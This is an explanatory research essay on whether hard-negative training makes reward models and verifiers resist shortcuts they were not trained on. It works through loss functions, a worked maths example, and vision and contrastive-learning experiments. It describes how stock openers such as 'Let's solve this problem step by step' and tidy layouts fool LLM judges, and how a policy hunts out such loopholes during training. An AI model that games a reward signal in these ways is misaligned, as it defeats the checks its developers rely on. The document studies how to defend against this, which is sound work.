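# How far hard negative training generalizes to unseen reward model shortcuts

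## What is hard negative training, and what would count as generalizing?

Hard negative training is a way of repairing a machine learning model that accepts wrong inputs for superficial reasons. Developers collect wrong examples that the model tends to accept, label them as wrong, and train the model on them. They now apply the method to reward models, which score other AI systems' answers during training. A language model trained against a flawed reward model drifts towards whatever earns a high score, so if a confident tone earns points, it learns to sound confident. It is still unclear how far training a reward model to reject one kind of bad answer helps it reject kinds that the training didn't cover.

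### Scores and verdicts

A preference reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training data consist of pairs: for a prompt x, one answer that people preferred (the chosen answer, y_c) and one that they passed over (the rejected answer, y_r). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training loss from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired comparisons, which turns two scores r into a probability:

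P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is large when the rejected answer outscores the chosen one, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A score of 7 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

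A generative verifier is a language model that writes its verdict instead. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and a candidate solution, and take the probability of the next word as the score:

score(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, question)

Training raises the verifier's probability of answering "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. In a variant, the verifier writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. Many verifiers also receive a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write such a verifier as a function J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the answer under test. A YES earns a reward of 1 and a NO earns 0. The verifier has no rival answer to compare with o, and a stock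 opening can be enough to get a YES.

### A wrong answer with a good opening

The running example is a school maths problem from a paper by Zhang and colleagues. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but come with 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so the new total is $26 and he saves $34. Someone who overlooks the word "each" would price the bundle at $8 and wrongly answer $42. Adding "Let's solve this problem step by step", one of the stock openings that Zhao and colleagues list, to the start of this wrong solution makes it begin like careful work but leaves the answer wrong.

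That opening is a cue, a surface feature of an input that correlates with the right label without causing it. Careful solutions may well begin this way more often than careless ones, but the sentence contributes nothing to the arithmetic. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the statistical half of the definition. An attribute a is suspect when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute is present changes the probability of the label y. This test alone would also flag a correct final number, so the definition needs the words "without causing it". *UNMASK* also distinguishes the cues in a dataset from the ones a trained model uses, which may be only some of them.

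A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one or more cues in place of the property the model is meant to judge. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. "Accept solutions that open with a promise of steps" is a shortcut with one cue, and "accept solutions that are long, are neatly laid out and open with a promise of steps" is a shortcut with three. Much of the confusion about repairs comes from treating a cue and a shortcut as the same thing. A repair that removes one cue from the second rule still leaves a shortcut based on the other two.

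A hard negative is a training example labelled wrong or non-matching that the current model tends to accept. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) give two principles for choosing negatives, and both apply to reward models. The label must really differ, and the model must currently treat the example as if it did not. We can check by arithmetic that the $42 solution is wrong, but whether it is *hard* depends on the reward model. An answer of "purple" is just as wrong, but it is nearly useless as a hard negative unless some reward model scores it highly. Once training has worked, the $42 solution with its confident opening becomes an easy negative, and any remaining hard negatives are other examples.

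### How a hard negative enters training

For a preference reward model, the hard negative is the rejected answer in a pair. For example, a plain, correct $34 solution can be paired with the wrong $42 solution that opens by promising to go step by step. In a toy model, an answer scores 1 for correct reasoning or 0 for wrong reasoning, plus a bonus b for that opening. If b is currently 2, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2. The gap is −1, so the model gives the right ranking a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size σ(−gap), which is 0.73 here, against 0.05 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by three points. Training therefore automatically gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and lowering b is one way to reduce the loss on this pair.

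What a hard negative can teach depends on the correct answer it is paired with. If the correct answer also opens with the promise of steps, b appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels, so the pair can teach the model about bundle prices but not about the bonus. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes roughly this kind of matched negative for a benchmark of reward models, using confusable wrong answers that can't be identified by length or formatting, some of them made by small edits to high-scoring answers. People call both designs hard negatives, although they teach the model different things.

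Training on the unmatched pair can also push b below zero, which turns the bonus into a penalty. The loss keeps falling, from 0.31 at b = 0 to 0.05 at b = −2. A model that penalizes every answer that promises steps has replaced one shortcut with its opposite. Only other training pairs, in which a correct answer has the opening and is preferred, counteract this.

The change is simpler for a verifier. The training example consists of the question, the reference answer $34, the $42 solution with its opening, and the label NO. The loss is −log P(NO | q, a*, o), which is 2.30 if the verifier assigns NO a probability of 0.1 and 0.11 if it assigns 0.9. Zhao and colleagues use only the first sentence of a solution as the negative, also labeled NO.

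Contrastive learning is the setting in which much of the theory of hard negatives grew up. A contrastive model turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers, and measures how similar two vectors are. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the standard loss, InfoNCE, which amounts to a multiple-choice question: pick the one true match among N candidates. In the form that Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, analyse, it reads:

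L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_k exp(s_k/τ) ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between a query and its match, and s_k is the similarity between the query and the k-th non-match. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between close and distant candidates. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the match. In the running example, the query is Tim's problem and the match is the $34 solution. The non-matches are solutions to other problems, plus the $42 solution, which shares all the names and prices.

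Differentiating with respect to one non-match gives

∂L/∂s_k = (1/τ) · exp(s_k/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) )

The denominator is the same for every non-match, so the relative push on each depends only on exp(s_k/τ). If τ is 0.1, the $42 solution has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, and a solution to some other problem has a similarity of 0.3, then the push on the $42 solution is e^5, or about 148, times as strong as the push on the other solution. At τ = 1, it would be only 1.6 times as strong. As Wang and Liu point out, the pull on the true match equals the sum of the pushes on the non-matches. A few near misses can therefore account for almost all of what the model learns from an example.

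With a single non-match and τ = 1, InfoNCE reduces to −log σ(s₊ − s₁), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarities in place of scores. Evidence from contrastive learning is therefore worth taking seriously for reward models. The parallel is imperfect because a contrastive model usually encodes the two items separately, while a reward model processes the prompt and answer together.

### Five levels of transfer

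Suppose developers train a reward model on wrong maths answers that open with "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and it now rejects the ones in its training data. The claim that this fix generalizes could mean any of the following.

1. The model rejects new examples of the trained cue. The same sentence opens a wrong answer to a different problem, about train times for instance.
2. It rejects reworded variants of the cue. The $42 solution now begins "We will take this carefully, one step at a time."
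3. It rejects other cues of the same family, a cue family being a group of cues that plausibly work on the model in the same way. The $42 solution begins "Thought process:" or "Solution", which promise reasoning without mentioning steps.
4. It rejects unrelated cues. The $42 solution has no special opening, but it runs to two pages, or has tidy headings, or ends by assuring the reader that every figure is right.
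5. It withstands whatever a policy finds when it optimizes against the repaired model. A policy is the model that reinforcement learning trains to raise the reward model's score. Nobody writes this test in advance. The policy might learn to follow the $42 solution with an invented note of approval from a maths teacher, or to produce something that no one would have thought to list.

The boundaries of level 3 are uncertain because grouping cues into families means guessing which ones affect a model in the same way, and their wording doesn't settle that. Zhao and colleagues sort their stock answers into reasoning openers, such as "Thought process:", and non-word symbols, such as a lone colon. But "Thought process:" also ends in a colon. If the colon is what sways a given verifier, the two cues belong in the same family for that verifier.

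Tests at levels 3 and 4 need held-out cues, which developers keep out of training to measure transfer to them. The usual measure for a verifier is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A useless verifier that answers NO to everything has a false positive rate of zero at every level, so a fair test also includes hard positives. These are altered answers that are still correct, such as the $34 solution with the promise of steps in front of it.

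### Why passing the early levels does not settle the later ones

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are larger and always sit at the top right or bottom left, while the moons sit in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, a rule based on location and a rule that counts white pixels all classify every picture correctly. Adding more pictures of the same kind cannot separate these rules; that takes a picture on which they disagree, such as a star in one of the moons' corners.

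The repaired reward model is in the same position. One rule that fits its new training data is "check the arithmetic". Another is "keep all the old habits, but reject promises of steps". Both reject the trained sentence on new problems, and both can reject its paraphrases, so either rule could produce perfect results at levels 1 and 2. The two rules give different results on a wrong answer that makes no promise but exploits a different shortcut, which is what level 4 tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that have equally strong held-out scores but may behave differently once conditions change.

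Optimization adds another problem because the policy's answers change during training while the test set stays fixed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates the true usefulness of an answer, u, from the learned score, r̂. A held-out test averages the error r̂ − u over answers already collected. Training pushes the policy toward answers with a high r̂, including those that score high because r̂ greatly overestimates u. These answers may be rare in the test set or missing from it. An error on one answer in ten thousand would hardly matter if the reward model only graded existing answers. But if the policy produces that answer during training, it is rewarded and becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

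According to *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021), one can derive hard negative mining by imagining an adversary that picks wrong items to maximize the model's loss. The policy is a similar adversary, but it searches against the repaired reward model, while the developers' negatives came from the old one.

Level 5 differs from level 4 in more than the number of cues, because its result depends on the policy trained against the reward model as well as on the reward model itself. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observe in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce a loophole only if the policy produces it and the verifier accepts it. They call the product of the two rates exposure. If a policy writes 256 answers per training step, 1% of them show some pattern, and the verifier accepts that pattern 80% of the time, the pattern earns about two rewards per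 step. If the policy never writes the pattern, it earns none, even if the verifier would always accept it. A reward model can therefore fail badly on an unrelated cue without affecting a policy that never produces it, or pass on every listed cue and still reward one that nobody listed. The result may change if the policy tends to produce different patterns or trains for longer.

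## Why might breaking one cue leave the others in place?

A reward model with three inputs is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows how a repair can pass levels 1 and 2 but fail level 4. The first input is a rough estimate of the answer's true quality, and it matches the label 80% of the time. The second, cue A, is whether the answer opens with "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the third, cue B, is whether it has a tidy layout with headings. Each cue appears in 90% of answers labeled good and 10% of those labeled bad, so it matches the label 90% of the time. Half of the training answers are labeled good and half bad. The inputs are independent given the label, so among answers labeled bad, for example, those with the opening are no more or less likely to have a tidy layout.

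Logistic regression gives each input a weight. It adds the weight to the score if the input points to a good answer, subtracts it if the input points to a bad one, and converts the total into a probability with σ. For independent inputs, the best weight is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the input agrees with the label. This weight is 1.39 for quality and 2.20 for each cue. With both cues added, the wrong $42 solution to Tim's cable problem scores −1.39 + 2.20 + 2.20 = 3.01, and the model accepts it with probability 0.95.

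Developers now train on hard negatives until the opening is equally common among good and bad answers. Its p falls to 0.5 and its weight to zero. The new data contain no evidence against tidy layouts, so B keeps its weight of 2.20, and the $42 solution still passes with probability 0.69. If the negatives break both cues, both weights fall to zero and the probability falls to 0.20. Removing cues can't lower it further, because the quality reading is itself wrong one time in five.

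Suppose instead that B is a copy of A in the original data, perhaps because one template produced both the opening and the headings. The two cues then act as one, with a combined weight of 2.20, and any split of that weight fits equally well. Gradient descent that starts from equal weights updates both identically, so each ends up at about 1.10. Breaking only A shifts the full 2.20 to B. The last three columns below give the probability of acceptance.

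| Training data | Weight of A | Weight of B | Bad answer, both cues | Bad answer, only B | Good answer, neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cues, no repair | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Independent cues, A broken | 0 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Copied cues, no repair | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Copied cues, A broken | 0 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Both cues broken | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

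Breaking the opening cue (A) raises the acceptance of a bad answer that has only the tidy layout (B) from 0.20 to 0.69, whether the cues are independent or copied. The model comes to rely more on layout only when the cues are copied. When they are independent, B's weight doesn't change. Before the repair, the missing opening counted against the answer and cancelled out the layout, but afterwards the missing opening no longer counts against it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls this a loss of accidental support. Adding B to an answer and measuring how far the score moves distinguishes the two cases. The shift is twice B's weight, so it stays at 4.39 for independent cues and doubles from 2.20 to 4.39 for copied ones.

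Alavi proves that, with any number of independent cues, breaking some of them sets their weights to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. As developers break more cues, the worst case, an answer on which every unbroken cue misleads, can only improve, although particular groups of answers can get worse. For correlated cues, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a regression example in which one real feature and two cues each have a weight of 2/3. Removing one cue raises the other's weight to 1.

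### What the arithmetic assumes

Breaking a cue completely takes a lot of data. Among 50 good and 50 bad answers, 45 good ones and 5 bad ones have the opening. Developers who only add negatives need 400 more bad answers with the opening before it is as common among bad answers (405 of 450) as among good ones. They must then reweight the classes so that the model doesn't just learn to reject more answers. Developers need less data if they edit answers instead, adding or removing the opening at random regardless of the label. If they edit only half of the answers, the opening still agrees with the label 70% of the time and keeps a weight of 0.85, and the $42 solution with both cues passes with probability 0.84.

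The example also assumes a weak quality signal. If quality agreed with the label 95% of the time, its weight would be 2.94, and breaking A alone would cut the $42 solution's probability of passing from 0.81 to 0.32. According to Alavi, a partial repair suffices once the weight of quality exceeds the combined weights of the unbroken cues. Developers therefore don't have to find every cue if the reward model is good enough at the actual task. Mislabelled negatives weaken the quality signal. If a tenth of the training answers have had their quality silently reversed, the weight of quality drops to 1.05, and with A broken the $42 solution passes with probability 0.76 instead of 0.69.

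The most important assumption for transfer is that the model represents the two cues separately. A neural network might instead compute one feature, something like "looks careful", that responds to both. Suppose that feature is the average of A and B and has a single weight. On the original independent data the weight is 4.39, or 2.20 per cue. After negatives break A, it falls to 2.20, or 1.10 per cue. A bad answer with only the tidy layout then passes with probability 0.20, compared with 0.69 under separate weights, so the negatives weaken B even though none of them target layout. But A also keeps half its strength, and an answer with both cues still passes with probability 0.69. Separate weights also fit the new data better, so longer training may split the shared feature if the network can represent the cues separately. Expecting transfer within a cue family therefore means assuming that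 the model uses shared features like this one.

### Networks learn the easy features first

Unlike logistic regression trained to its optimum, neural networks often don't weight each input according to how well it predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. At test time they shuffled one half across the examples to see which the networks used. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. On synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones.

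One explanation is that the loss gradient is close to zero once one feature ranks the training pairs correctly, so the network learns little from a second useful feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarizes work on this effect, called gradient starvation, in which a stronger first feature weakens the network's response to the second. (Contrastive training has its own form of feature suppression.) When hard negatives make A unreliable, the errors return and the gradient grows again. B may well be the next easiest feature to learn, since checking arithmetic is harder than noticing headings. A network's reliance on B could therefore grow even if the cues are independent, which the logistic model rules out.

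Gradients may be only part of the explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* also reports that optimizers which use no gradients favour simple solutions, possibly because such solutions take up far more of the space of possible networks. Changing the optimizer might therefore not help much, but more data might. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression. They predict that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the better predictions save more bits than the added complexity uses, and that saving grows with the number of examples. Their experiments on partly synthetic data matched this prediction.

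Shortcuts also raise ordinary test accuracy. On its original data, the three-input model is right 95% of the time with both cues, 90% with A broken and 80% with both broken. Developers who watched only accuracy would conclude that the repair had made the model worse. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression.

The remaining cues can also be hard to find. If the three-input model had a third cue as strong as A and B, and the $42 solution had all three, removing any one would still leave the solution with a 0.69 chance of passing. A test that removes one cue at a time and checks whether the verdict changes would therefore find nothing. Alavi saw this problem in a network trained on images containing eight redundant cues. The changed-verdict test found none of them in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change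 in score found all eight. This may be one reason retrained reward models reveal exploits that nobody had noticed.

### How many environments it takes

Developers rarely know every cue, so they might hope that sufficiently varied data would expose the ones they missed. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how much variety a linear model needs. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model on data from several environments, meaning datasets in which the cues relate to the label in different ways. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The paper proves that if there are E environments and the unreliable features can vary in d_e dimensions, the best classifier that uses only the reliable features is the optimum of IRM if and only if E > d_e.

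Suppose there are two cues, A and B, and good answers have average cue strengths of (1, 1) in the original data and (0, 1) in a second dataset that breaks A. Bad answers have the opposite averages, and the spread around them is the same everywhere. A combination p₁A + p₂B looks reliable if it predicts the label equally well in both datasets, which requires p₁ + p₂ = p₂. This means p₁ = 0, which leaves B on its own. IRM therefore can't distinguish B from a feature that always works. Adding a third dataset that breaks B, with average strengths of (1, 0), rules B out.

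The theorem assumes Gaussian features that combine linearly into the input, unlimited examples from each environment, and a learner that is told which environment each example came from. The failure result for E ≤ d_e also requires the environments' averages to be linearly independent. The theorem applies to learners that are not told which features are cues. Developers who know about both A and B can randomize both at once, so they don't need a third environment.

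Hard negative training normally uses the standard loss rather than IRM, but the outlook is no better. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows, in a variant of the same setting, that if the environments don't outnumber the cue dimensions, there are cases in which any linear classifier accurate enough in every environment is wrong at least half the time once the cues reverse. The number of environments needed depends on the method. The paper's own algorithm discards unreliable features in rounds, using new environments each time, and the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the cue dimensions, provided that the cues' variability differs randomly between environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) divides the requirement by the number of classes. With 100 cue dimensions and ten classes, 11 environments would be enough instead of 101,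 although a verifier with two verdicts would gain much less.

Reward models aren't linear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear models is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data but relies on the cues when the test data are far enough from the training data. This predictor scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

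### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested multiple cues with a dataset called UrbanCars. Each of its 8,000 training images shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two cues are independent given the type of car, as in the first version of the three-input model.

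Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training set. The researchers then applied methods that use labels for one cue but not the other. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group of images with the highest loss. Domain-independent training learns a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue. Subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size, and last-layer retraining does the same but updates only the network's final layer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

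| Method | Cue with labels | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| GroupDRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
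| Domain-independent | object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

In all eight cases the gap for the labelled cue shrank and the gap for the other one grew. These figures don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others. Once a method has removed the background cue, a matching background no longer helps the network classify a car that stands next to the wrong object, so the object gap would widen even if the network relied on objects no more than before. The last column fits this explanation. Where domain-independent training or subsampling eliminated a cue, accuracy with only the other cue mismatched is almost the same as with both mismatched. The gap with both mismatched also narrowed in every case, as Alavi's theorem predicts for the worst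 group.

Lost data probably also contributes to the largest figure, −60.2. Subsampling to balance the groups on one cue leaves about 800 of the 8,000 images, and according to Marty and colleagues, small datasets favour simple features. With labels for both cues, all the methods shrank both gaps, but subsampling then left only about 80 images, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%.

Methods that guess the cue labels from a partly trained network did no better, because the network picks up the cues at different times. One of them, EIIL, left a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7 when it used a network trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data). With two epochs, the gaps were 21.5 and 6.8. The paper's own method needs a list of the cues in advance and trains a separate final layer on edited images for each one. It reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the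 object gap to 2.7, and the gap when both cues were mismatched to 5.9.

A second experiment is closer to hard negative training. Many of the carton pictures in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, have Chinese watermarks, and networks trained on it tend to classify watermarked images as cartons. Li and colleagues put random characters, in random sizes and positions, on training images of every class, so that a watermarked goldfish acted as a hard negative for "carton". A fixed test phrase cut accuracy by 25.4 points before this repair and by 5.8 points after it, so the repair carried over to new wording, which is level 2. It did not reduce the network's reliance on background, where the gap went from 5.19 to 5.34 points, and barely reduced its reliance on texture.

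After repairs aimed at texture or background, a watermark raised accuracy on carton pictures by 36 percentage points, up from 30 before. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures and is weak evidence.

The watermark also shows how a network can respond to a whole cue family. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the original phrase raised an unrepaired network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, a Korean phrase by 34, a Japanese one by 18 and the English word "shortcut" by 8. The network seems to respond to something like dense, unfamiliar lettering, and cues can belong to the family to different degrees.

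### Later replications

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars in 2026 and found the same pattern. One earlier method closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points. Training on edits that randomized both cues closed all the gaps. In a larger test, Alavi added four artificial cues to pictures of cats and dogs (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating) and trained networks with every possible subset of the cues broken. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when a cue that had pointed to the right answer was broken while another cue still pointed to the wrong one. Accuracy on the worst group nevertheless rose from zero with no cues broken to 70.9% with all four broken. Of the statistically significant changes across groups, 97.6% went in the direction the simple additive model predicts.

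The damage was milder with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second cue. Breaking the background cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. The gain was much larger than the loss, which suggests that a pretrained network that has already learned the task reasonably well can tolerate having only one cue broken. But the gain disappeared when 5% of the edited images had the wrong bird for their label, with accuracy on the worst group falling to 63.4%.

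*Inference Dynamics* (2026) also found that correcting for one cue doesn't always have side effects. Its method adjusts a trained classifier's internal processing as the classifier handles an image, without retraining. On UrbanCars, correcting for one cue noticeably increased the influence of the other in 11.8% of cases, usually by a limited amount. The figure may be higher for a retrained model, since retraining lets a network learn new weights and this method doesn't.

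Among these experiments, Alavi's network with eight cues tests level 4 most directly. Alavi broke four of the cues and then checked images on which only the other four were misleading. Accuracy on those images fell by 42.4 points on average, and none of the 15 groups improved significantly, whereas accuracy should have risen if the network had learned to rely less on cues in general. But the cues were unrelated visual marks, chosen so that each could be edited exactly, and a network is unlikely to represent them with a shared feature. Openings that all promise careful reasoning are much more alike, so the result is weaker evidence against transfer at level 3.

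## What do hard negatives teach in contrastive learning?

The features that a network represents depend partly on the negatives it trains on. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, using images that each combine one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. A contrastive model learns to match two randomly altered copies of an image among copies of other images, which are the negatives. The training objective doesn't specify whether to match them by colour, shape or texture.

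The encoder, which turns each image into a vector, suppresses a feature if the vectors have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. If it suppresses colour, for example, nobody could tell from a vector whether the image was red or blue. The encoder distinguishes a feature if images with different values of that feature never share a vector.

The InfoNCE loss doesn't determine which features an encoder learns. Assuming unlimited negatives and features that vary continuously and evenly, Robinson and colleagues prove that, for any given feature, one encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while suppressing it and another can reach the same loss while distinguishing it. An encoder that records only colour minimizes the loss by giving both copies of an image the same vector and spreading different images evenly. An encoder that records only shape does equally well. In practice,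 training tended to favour colour. Across 33 encoders trained with different settings, those with lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

### Harder pairs trade one feature for another

Robinson and colleagues made the matching harder either by lowering the temperature τ, which concentrates training on the closest non-matches, or by sampling more non-matches that resembled the query. With easy matching, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Making the matching harder improved how they represented shape and texture but worsened how they represented colour.

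A second proof explains the trade-off. It shows that if the match and all the non-matches share a feature, any encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. Hard negatives come close to this condition, because the hardest negatives for an encoder that relies on colour are images of the same colour. The loss is lower when the compared images are spread over the whole space of vectors. If red images are compared only with red images, and blue only with blue, each group spreads over the whole space, so the two groups overlap completely and the vectors no longer encode colour.

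Negatives matched on a cue can remove it from a contrastive model without removing it from a reward model. When both answers in a preference pair share a cue, the cue cancels out of the reward model's loss, so training doesn't change the bonus the model gives it.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. The method weakens the features the encoder is currently using and trains the encoder to match the images anyway. It modifies the embedding vectors directly, so nobody has to edit images or identify the cues.

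1. The encoder turns the query, its match and the non-matches into vectors of length 1.
2. An imagined adversary may move each of the other vectors by a distance of at most ε, and does so in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The gradient shows that this means moving the non-matches towards the query and the match away from it.
3. Because the query's vector has length 1, each non-match's similarity s_k rises by exactly ε and the match's similarity s₊ falls by ε. The new loss therefore needs no search:

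L_ε = −log [ exp((s₊ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s₊ − ε)/τ) + Σ_k exp((s_k + ε)/τ) ) ]

4. Training minimizes the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

Suppose colour alone gives the match a similarity of 0.8 and a single non-match 0.3, with τ at 0.1. The ordinary loss is 0.007, so the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from this example. With ε at 0.1, the gap between the two similarities shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 and the loss is 0.049, about seven times as large. The encoder can reduce this loss by also using shape.

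The method improved all three features at every temperature tested. Gains on realistic images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but results for some other medical outcomes barely changed.

With one non-match, L_ε is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, which means the match has to outscore the non-match by an extra 2ε. Developers could easily add such a margin to a reward model's loss, but it might not have the same effect. The similarity of two vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1, which limits how far an encoder can widen the gap with colour alone. A reward model's scores have no such limit, so the model could meet the margin by putting more weight on the cue it already uses.

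### What has followed since 2021

Feature suppression has persisted despite the early fixes. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that when every training image carries its own watermark, the loss of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, quickly drops to zero, leaving little training signal for learning what the image shows. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) summarizes work by Xue and colleagues that links the problem to networks' tendency to learn easy features. Methods from 2024 address the problem by choosing negatives from the query's own cluster or adding a second task in which the model reconstructs its input.

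Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, instead changed the training data of a model that matches audio clips to captions. Adding a large set of speech recordings raised the model's accuracy at recognizing spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its accuracy at recognizing a speaker's emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named emotions or sounds such as laughter left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. The model can match a caption about a man yelling near some ducks to its clip, for example, by recognizing only the ducks. Training on only 7,442 clips, in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences in different moods, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% and lowered keyword accuracy by five points.

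Tonmoy then tried to improve results with the larger set. Grouping clips with similar scenes made the negatives more similar, the usual measure of hardness, but emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random grouping. The captions still differed in small details, so the model could tell them apart without using emotion. Replacing each caption with one that stated only the tone of voice raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. This gain is harder to interpret because the new captions resemble class labels, and Tonmoy concedes that one could see the change as turning the task into classification. On recordings of improvised speech, the gain was only two points.

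The failed grouping points to a risk in collecting hard negatives for a reward model. If the wrong answers also differ from the good ones in length or phrasing, the model can learn to reject them by that difference.

### Captions with swapped words

Image-text models provide a closer test, because researchers have used deliberately wrong sentences to repair them. CLIP, the best-known of these models, turns pictures and captions into vectors and learns to match them. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that such models often can't tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Most of them still matched pictures and captions almost as well after the researchers shuffled the words. Ordinary training therefore does little to discourage the shortcut of checking only which words appear.

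Their repair, NegCLIP, adds a reordered copy of each caption to the non-matches in the InfoNCE loss. The copy uses the same words, so the words alone no longer identify the right caption. NegCLIP also adds similar pictures to each batch. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) builds a newer method on NegCLIP's loss. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell which adjective belongs to which object. CLIP scored 60.5% and NegCLIP scored 70.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

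Flaws in the tests had inflated such gains. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang et al., 2023) tested two models that never saw the pictures, one that rated how plausible a caption was and one that rated its grammar. By choosing the caption with the higher rating, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks. The incorrect captions came from simple rules, and many were absurd or ungrammatical. A model fine-tuned on similar captions could improve its score by learning to spot bad sentences.

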